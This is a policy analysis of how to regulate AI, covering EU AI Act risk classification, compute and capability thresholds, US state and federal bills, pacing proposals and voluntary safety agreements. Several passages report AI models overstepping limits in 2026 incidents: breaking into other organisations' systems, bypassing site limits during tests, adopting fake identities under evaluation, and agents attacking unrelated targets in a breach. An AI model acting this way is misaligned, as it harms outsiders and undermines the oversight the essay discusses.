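| Unit counted | AI system | Start-up, by its riskiest use |
| High-risk | 18% | 23% |
| Transparency duties | No separate figure | 23% |
| Low-risk | 42% | 43% |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% |

If every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, the share would be 58% in the first study and 34% in the second. The unclear cases in 2023 concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where mistakes could be serious.

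The two studies used different samples and methods, so the fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law became clearer. The first sample was mainly industrial, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, and the researchers did not consider the exemption for minor tasks. They also lacked the information to classify some products. In the later study, a language model sorted 2,451 uses found on websites and in other public material, and legal experts then reviewed the results. No regulator or court has confirmed the classifications, so even the clear ones could be wrong.

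The appliedAI Institute for Europe's study shows that many start-ups could face the high-risk duties, but it doesn't refute the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15%. The Commission was estimating the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the study counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its uses was. On that basis, the institute reports a high-risk share of 25.4%, leaving out the 69 unclear start-ups, and concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German start-ups. But the 628 start-ups had about four uses each. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, such uses would make up about 6% of the total, which is within the Commission's range.

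High-risk start-ups were especially common in health, transport and human resources. Of the 111 start-ups that build generative AI, only 12% had high-risk duties, while 59% had transparency duties.

### A diagnostic tool reused for insurance

Using a medical tool for a new purpose can be dangerous even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients referred to a clinic, 200 of whom have cancer, it flags 180 people correctly and 40 wrongly. An insurer then uses the system on 1,000 applicants, only five of whom have cancer. The system now flags four or five people correctly and about 50 wrongly. A positive result is right about 82% of the time in the clinic but only about 8% of the time at the insurer, so the insurer might overcharge dozens of healthy people.

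The case for regulating by application is strong here because testing the software in the clinic would not reveal the problem. The draft guidelines require reassessment of only some new uses.

| Use of the tool | Treatment under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a patient | High-risk if device law requires outside assessment |
| Deciding whether to offer life or health insurance, or at what price | High-risk |
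| Checking a claim on a private health policy | Outside the insurance category |
| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | High-risk |

A rejected claim could be as serious for a patient as a rejected application, since either might leave them unable to pay for treatment. The European Commission accepts that claims handling may affect how people benefit from their insurance, but distinguishes it from pricing or assessing an applicant's risk. This distinction follows the wording of the Act, but is hard to justify by the size of the harm.

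The type of data a system uses can also affect its classification. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) points out that a system which infers a patient's health from heart or brain signals counts as biometric categorisation and is therefore high-risk. A heart-monitoring tool might therefore face strict duties in a use where a scan-reading tool would not.

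Industry groups also dispute what the insurance category covers. The draft guidelines include some personal pensions, but PensionsEurope (2026) objects that the Act mentions only life and health insurance and that guidelines should not extend its scope. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the developer's duties. The original developer must then supply documents, describe known failures and give technical access. But under the European Union's amended rules, the developer owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An insurer that ignored such a warning would be responsible for a system it might not understand.

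### A chatbot that gives medical advice

In 2020, the European Commission noted that AI raises different safety and legal questions when it informs a doctor, informs a patient directly or treats the patient itself. The distinction makes sense, since a doctor may notice a mistake that a patient would not. But while the AI Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, it does not list general medical advice. A chatbot that advises patients is therefore high-risk mainly if its intended purpose makes it a medical device that needs outside assessment.

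A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing skin cancer has clearly given it a medical purpose. A general assistant that people also ask about their symptoms is harder to classify. If its developer consistently excludes medical use, those questions count as misuse, even when the developer could have predicted them. The same wrong answer from either product could do a patient the same harm.

The European Commission's draft guidelines partly close this gap. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. But a general assistant can rank job applicants, so a strict reading would make nearly every such assistant high-risk unless its documents ruled out high-risk uses. A company could then avoid the full duties through careful drafting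 even if millions of people misused its assistant, while a rarely misused assistant could face them. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking how people use a product. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models may also cover some dangers that classification by use misses.

### China and the United Kingdom

China has regulated several applications one at a time. Rules in force since March 2022 cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or set delivery workers' routes. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations, must not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and must protect delivery workers' pay and rest. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require labels on content that could mislead the public. Services that edit people's faces or voices must also prompt users to get those people's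 consent. A third set, in force since August 2023, covers generative AI but exempts systems that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the public.

Regulators can respond quickly to a new product by writing separate rules for it. China's generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Separate rules can also include duties suited to one use, such as letting users turn off recommendations, which would mean little for a diagnostic tool. But a service that generates videos and recommends them may have to follow all three sets of rules. The choice of applications reflects political control as well as safety. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, and generative AI must uphold "core socialist values".

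The United Kingdom chose to rely on existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. It did not initially give these principles legal force. The government argued that a chatbot for an online clothing shop should not face the same regulation as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. The medicines regulator would handle the diagnostic chatbot under medical device law, while a hiring tool would fall under discrimination and data protection law.

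This approach uses the knowledge of existing regulators, and it does not require Parliament to keep a list of risky uses up to date. However, a product can fall outside every regulator's remit or come under several regulators with different powers and budgets. Britain also has the same problem with intended purpose as the EU. Software is generally a medical device only if its maker gives it a medical purpose, so a general chatbot that patients consult on their own initiative is hard for the medicines regulator to regulate.

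### Compliance costs and the case for trust

The most specific estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes. A firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. For all 142 high-risk start-ups, that would total €31 million to €45 million. The study predates the final law and its exemptions, so the real cost could be quite different. Smaller firms would have less revenue to cover the cost.

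There is less evidence that these costs have stopped anyone from innovating. Founders of generative AI companies complain about the Act's complexity and the resources it demands, but their complaints do not show which products they abandoned. The institute found no difference in private funding between high-risk and low-risk start-ups, though it warns that this finding is purely descriptive. Investors may expect the costs to be manageable, or may not have considered them yet. Rogers's study of medical devices makes some loss of innovation plausible, but nobody can measure the effect of complying with high-risk duties before those duties begin.

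Supporters of the Act reply that clear duties can increase adoption. In its impact assessment for the law, the European Commission argued that strong requirements would give citizens the confidence to use AI and encourage businesses to develop it. IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* applies a similar argument to medical emergencies and driverless cars, where some harm may be unavoidable. Without a framework for judging such systems, hospitals and carmakers may be slow to adopt AI that is safer than people.

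These are predictions about how buyers will behave, and neither document tests them on AI buyers. The medical-device research offers indirect support, since Stern found that approval was faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. The EU has been slow to provide the same clarity for AI: the Commission was supposed to issue its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May.

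For the rules to increase trust, buyers also need to know which products comply. From December 2027, a private employer may choose between a new recruitment tool that meets the requirements and an older one that is exempt. If the older tool is cheaper and the employer can't tell which one complies, the compliant developer bears the cost without gaining extra trust.

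## Regulating general-purpose models by capability or developer

A list of high-risk uses works best when a product has a purpose before it can hurt anyone. A general-purpose model may not have one. It can be part of many development races at once, and its developer trains and tests it before customers decide how to use it. If the danger appears during training or testing, a rule that applies only to particular uses comes too late. Legislators have therefore tried to target models based on their capabilities or the computation used to train them, or to target the companies that build them.

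### Dangers that arise before a product has a use

Several incidents in 2026 happened at this early stage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some during tests and some while working for the company's own staff. A few of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports.

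Four earlier cases were more serious, because the models got into other organisations' systems without permission. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) notes a separate incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took on several fake identities while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it.

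None of these models was ranking job applicants or diagnosing patients at the time, so a longer list of high-risk uses would not have covered them. The EU's AI Act also exempts most research and testing done before a product goes on sale. The incidents show that a model can affect outsiders before it has any customers. They are weak evidence of how much damage a more capable model could do, and faulty set-ups contributed to some of them.

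### Computation used in training

Most laws on general-purpose models start from the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training from the number of chips and how long they will run, so it knows early whether the rule will apply. The figure is also a rough guide to capability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

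A compute threshold covers large models regardless of their intended use, but it misses models that became capable with less training compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that the small model inherits much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Newer "reasoning" models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

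California's threshold of 10^26 operations becomes both too high and too low over time. It becomes too high because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in January 2030 could match a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 with an eighth as many, far below the threshold. The threshold also becomes too low, because the largest models keep growing. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

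A legislature can't correct both faults with one new number. It would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10^25 by 2030 to keep covering every model as capable as a regulated model of 2026, but raise it to keep covering only a handful of leading models. Lowering it makes sense if the danger comes from a particular skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the skill is no less dangerous once 200 models have it. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has studied yet, the newest models matter most, so the legislature can raise the threshold and the regulator can stop covering older ones.

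### Measured capabilities

A capability test applies a rule to any model that can do something dangerous, however its developer built it. It can cover a distilled model that a compute threshold would miss, and gains in training efficiency don't make it obsolete. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

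The drawback is that someone has to measure the capability, which is possible only once a model is at least partly trained. By then the developer has spent most of the money and has a strong reason to dispute the result. The tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Even when they measure the right ability, the result may be too imprecise to settle a legal question. For example, METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would not have shown whether the model fell under a law for models capable of 24-hour tasks.

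Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself create the danger, as the 2026 incidents show. A law that requires more of these tests should therefore also set conditions for running them, starting with proper isolation from the internet.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal blueprint, warns that a capability test restrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The blueprint relies on private assessors, but that industry would have to be built from scratch. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading laboratories to examine.

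LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using computation as the first filter and capability tests as a complement. This spares the regulator from testing thousands of harmless models, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold would go untested. The regulator therefore needs some way to find out about suspicious models below the threshold and have them tested.

### The developer as an organisation

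A developer-based rule applies to a company, usually one above a certain size. It suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as guarding against theft of its models or protecting employees who report dangers, and it can also cover what the company does with unreleased models. Revenue is an easy measure of size to check and a hard one to dispute. A House draft published in June 2026 applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered.

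Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A new laboratory with billions from investors but nothing on sale would be exempt, even if its model were the most capable in the world. As the industry grows, the test will also cover more companies that earn $500 million, whether or not their models are dangerous.

Brookings also reports a worry that the threshold creates a "regulatory cliff". Suppose the duties cost $20 million a year and a developer's profit before that cost is 10% of its revenue. When its revenue passes $500 million, its profit falls from almost $50 million to about $30 million, and doesn't recover until revenue reaches $700 million. A slow-growing company might prefer to keep its revenue below the threshold. The problem matters less for a company that doubles its sales every year, and a regulator could reduce it by phasing in the duties.

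Legislators often narrow a rule by requiring a model or company to meet two criteria. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply if a system cost more than $100 million in computing to train and had earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents in structured tests. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

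By contrast, Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act relies almost entirely on who the developer is. Every AI company would need a public charter, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve theirs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". It is therefore unclear whether a supermarket that trains a model to predict milk sales would need a charter. If it would, the rule would be close to a blanket one rather than a targeted one.

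### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test those models for catastrophic dangers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm.

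The bill split both politicians and the industry. In *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, a radio report from the weeks before the governor's decision, Myrow quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said providers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the bill expected of them. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well intentioned but ill informed, while Elon Musk supported it. Ng's objection has some force. The bill named the harms it was meant to prevent, among them biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but a developer can know what it must prevent without knowing which precautions a court will think sufficient.

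Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He said it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

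The objection that large models do many harmless things supports a narrower law, while the objection that small models can be dangerous supports a broader one. The setting in which a model is used also predicts some harms better than others. It matters a great deal for a tool that ranks job applicants, but much less for help with a biological weapon, because the person asking for that help will not declare a high-risk use.

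Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published the following June, recommended more transparency and independent scrutiny, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

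SB 53 is a much milder law than SB 1047. During debate, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. A state department now recommends changes to those definitions each year. Newsom signed the law even though it still selects models by size and ignores the setting in which they are used, which suggests that he cared at least as much about how heavy the duties were as about which test triggered them.

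AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Transparency requirements achieve less if companies treat them as paperwork. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety document for SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so companies might not have to report events like those of 2026.

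California may soon return to stronger regulation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new report for Newsom, published in November, that recommends giving the state power to limit how far AI improves itself and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on these recommendations from January.

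### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other legislatures have adopted definitions close to California's. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models too, but amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition with California's, which leaves them out. The Illinois law uses the same thresholds and is the first to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. KPMG adds that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds.

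| Law | Models covered | Stricter duties for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Enacted |
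| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 operations | No revenue test | Duties apply since August 2025 |

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. This is close to what LawAI recommends. A threshold of 10^25 will also stay effective for longer than one of 10^26. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it will take about four and a half years before a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today can be trained with fewer than 10^25. The disadvantage is that the EU has to deal with more models now, some of which need no special treatment.

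Because the EU compares models with the most advanced ones, a developer whose rivals have moved ahead might argue that its model no longer belongs in the strict class, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about internal and external audits. The White House has since given the developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

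*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
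| Standard for release | No binding federal standards | Approval needed for each advanced model | Government safety standards |
| Other features | Treats self-improving AI as a separate catastrophic risk | Amounts to a licensing system | Can limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three bills choose what to regulate by model and developer rather than by use, but they apply at different points in a model's life. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would put its main check at release. While waiting for approval, a developer could use a dangerous model inside the company unless the regulator intervened. The FRONTIER Act, as Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte first introduced it, would set duties according to what a system can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties. The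 FRONTIER Act's audit requirements also depended on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest, with evaluators testing models before a company used them internally. The regulator could also require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. This is the closest match to the incidents of 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, one of the sponsors cites models that broke out of test environments as a reason for the bill.

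However, while the emergency powers would begin almost at once, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, developers will by then need less than half as much computation to match today's models, so the regulator's definitions would be out of date before it started work.

The proposals are more likely to pass than they would have been a year earlier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. But Trump has resisted measures that could hold the industry back, and the states may act first.

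### Restraining only the most capable systems

Some proposals would slow or stop only the race to build the most capable general AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which, according to WLRN, they define as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or are capable enough to dominate humans. An AI that reads medical scans would remain legal under any sensible interpretation of this definition, even if it found more tumours than a radiologist, because it can do nothing else.

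The definition would be hard to apply to borderline systems. General-purpose models already surpass most people at mathematics but do worse than them at other tasks, so a court would have to decide how many such abilities are enough and whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert. The second part of the definition is even harder to apply, because no one can safely and directly test whether a system could overthrow a government.

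Others want to slow this race without ending it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed within a country or internationally. Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

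Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This fits the result from Gans's model that delay is worthwhile only if society learns enough from it. Amodei's claim about the benefit of extra time is the part of his argument that most needs evidence, since he does not show that alignment research would advance that much in two years.

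His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

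In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal, which would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Suppose each generation takes six months to build using the previous one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months, so developers would produce four generations in three years instead of six. If AI research sped up until a generation took one month, the same wait would make the cycle four months and cut the pace to a quarter. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI is improving fastest, without the regulator having to predict when that will be. But developers could weaken its effect by doing other preparatory work during the wait, or by making each generation a larger step.

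In the model of three laboratories described earlier, a common limit on research also works better than separate safety duties for each developer. But critics of pacing think a slower race would still end in disaster. Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), insists on banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The disagreement is mostly about whether the extra time would be enough, and no one has the evidence to settle it.

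### Whether general and specialised AI can be separated

To restrain one race, a regulator has to tell it apart from the others, but products often belong to several. If a company builds its scan reader by adapting a general-purpose model, slowing the next general-purpose model also delays the next scan reader. Developers can also combine many narrow systems to do what none of them could do alone.

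The regulator only has to find the systems above the capability threshold, though, and few developers can build those. Makers of specialised products could keep adapting models below it. Linked systems are a more serious problem, but the regulator could test them together, as the developer runs them.

This reply doesn't answer Newsom's concern about small, specialised models. A system that only designs proteins could help someone make a toxin. Even the ability that worries Amodei most, building better AI, could appear in a model that is mediocre at everything else. A rule for the most capable systems would need separate provisions for a few narrow skills like these.

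Maldonado similarly argues that frontier laws should deal only with catastrophic risks and leave everyday harms, such as discrimination and misuse of data, to laws on how people use AI. A hiring tool built on a frontier model would then fall under both kinds of law, for different reasons.

### Rivals abroad

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most capable systems may come from China, possibly with weaker safeguards.

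ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the American lead is more secure than it looks, because Chinese laboratories depend on learning from American models' outputs and copying methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. When American companies hold back their models for longer, Chinese laboratories have less to learn from.

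ChinaTalk also notes that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last. If that multiple is ten, a laboratory that gives up half its computing power falls only about 0.3 of a step behind where it would have been. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases would probably preserve the lead.

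These are estimates of something both sides keep secret, and they assume that China would not respond by spending more. Delaying releases reduces the lead over China the least, but it leaves companies free to build and use more capable models internally, where the incidents of 2026 began. Limits that would slow this internal work would reduce the lead more.

Amodei wants to protect the lead by combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which could make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the pacing proposal an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". But the two governments have not refused all cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

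### Entrenched firms and delayed research

Rules for the most capable systems could protect the companies that already build them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a paper in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, warns of "regulatory moats". An audit that costs $10 million is a small expense for a company with $20 billion in sales but could ruin one with $20 million.

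Rules that impose fixed costs favour large firms. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers, which Amodei supports, according to Lawfare. Revenue thresholds do this, but they also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model. A limit on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first and lets everyone behind it catch up, so a leading company that accepts one gives up some of its advantage.

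Leading companies can also protect themselves by lobbying for a weak law. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November proposals are stricter. Legislators therefore have good reason to judge a company by the bills it promotes as well as by what its chief executive writes.

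Slowing general-purpose models could also delay useful research. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If those cures depend on general-purpose models above the regulatory threshold, the delay could lead to many deaths, and exempting specialised medical AI would prevent only some of them.

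Supporters of pacing reply that researchers could keep using every existing model, and that medicine has not yet made full use of them. Drugs also need years of trials after discovery, so delaying a model by a few months may delay treatment by less. The reply is stronger for a 90-day wait than for a permanent ban, which would rule out any cure that requires superintelligence. Supporters of the ban have to believe either that the cures can be found without superintelligence or that the risk of disaster outweighs losing them.

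## Rules that do not depend on a forecast

A regulator that cannot tell which races will end badly has options besides regulating all of them. It can let developers sort themselves by choosing whether to sign a safety agreement, set a limit and adjust it as evidence comes in, or make developers pay for harm after it happens. These rules need less foresight than a list of dangerous uses or a capability threshold, but each still requires someone to have some information.

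### Agreements that developers may refuse

Han and colleagues connected AI races with the Collingridge dilemma and proposed a way around it, first in a 2021 preprint and then in a 2022 journal article. In their model, two developers decide before a race whether to sign an agreement to take precautions throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then skips precautions can be slowed down as a penalty, but one that refuses to sign faces no penalty, however careless it is.

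The simulated population contains five kinds of developer. Two never sign, one always careful and the other always careless. Cheats sign and then skip precautions. The last two kinds sign and keep their word, but they take precautions only if the other developer has also signed. One of these two kinds also punishes cheats, which slows its own development too.

A short calculation from the model's payoffs shows why nobody has to estimate the risk for the regulator. It leaves out the small cost of signing and, as before, counts the income of two careful developers as 1 each per round. Two honest signers earn 1 each. If either developer is a careless non-signer, both skip precautions and earn s(1 − p_r) each. By the test for risk dominance, honest signing spreads when

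1 + s(1 − p_r) > s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is also the risk above which developers as a group gain from precautions. With a speed advantage of 1.5, that threshold is 0.33, but without an agreement, careful conduct spreads only above 0.78. Developers therefore sign an agreement in the races where precautions benefit them as a group and refuse in the others.

The calculation assumes that cheating is not worthwhile, which depends on the penalty. Suppose an honest signer slows itself by 0.3 to slow a cheat by 1.0. The signer then moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the cheat loses the race. If punishing slows the signer by 1.0, the signer stops and the cheat wins slowly. Cheating then has the advantage over punishing at risks up to 0.60. Han and colleagues found cheats in their simulations when punishment was inefficient, and they suggest that developers could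 punish a cheat by damaging its public reputation.

The table compares their results with those for a penalty on all careless developers.

| Zone | Penalty on every careless developer | Penalty only on signers who cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Cheap, strong penalties suppress careless conduct and lower income | Careless non-signers prevail and keep the higher income |
| Dilemma | Careless conduct stays common if penalties are inefficient | Careless conduct is usually rarer |
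| Compliance | Careful conduct prevails | Careful conduct prevails |

The pattern was similar when an outside institution punished the cheats. When the penalty applied to everyone, halving it reduced the damage in the innovation zone but also reduced the benefit in the dilemma zone.

### Why signers turn careless beside non-signers

The agreement works because honest signers also skip precautions when a rival refuses to sign. If they took precautions anyway, a careless non-signer would win the whole prize, and refusing to sign would be advantageous up to a risk of 0.78.

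In an appendix to the preprint, Han and colleagues tried a version in which ordinary signers stay careful whatever the other developer does, and safety hardly changed. But the signers who punish cheats still became careless when facing non-signers, so this version does not show that the agreement would work without that threat.

A regulator would find it awkward to endorse this threat. If 80 of 100 developers sign honestly and race in random pairs, both sides take precautions in about 64% of races. In another 32%, a developer that was willing to take precautions skips them because its rival refused to sign. A law requiring signers to take precautions whether or not their rival signed would protect the public in those races at first, but it would make refusing to sign profitable again.

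Agreements are even harder to make work in larger races. If signers are careful only when every competitor has signed, and each developer has a 90% chance of signing, then everyone signs in 81% of races between two developers, 59% between five and 35% between ten. Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work, although they expect the same broad conclusions to hold.

The agreement also does not protect outsiders when developers prefer to take the risk. Suppose each setback harms outsiders nine times as much as it harms the developer. Society then benefits from precautions when the risk is above 0.03, but developers sign only when it is above 0.33. Between 0.03 and 0.33, they refuse to sign and the rule exempts them from punishment. A government could make signing more attractive, for example by buying only from signers, but it would have to decide which races warrant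 the extra pressure.

The regulator still needs to know what counts as a precaution and whether signers are taking it. Developers have to notice how risky their race is and respond. The paid participants in the race experiment were about as careless when the risk was 90% as when it was 60%, which is a reason to doubt that real developers would sort themselves by risk as neatly as simulated ones.

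### How companies have kept their voluntary pledges

AI companies have signed many safety pledges, most of which carry no penalty for breaking them. In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments from leading developers, including outside testing and protection against theft of their models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 companies that eventually signed. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

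The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its models well but didn't disclose how would score zero. Some of the 11 also had little to protect, because they mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future pledges to each company's role, since a uniform pledge can fit as poorly as a blanket law. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest, but they might have published the same material without a pledge.

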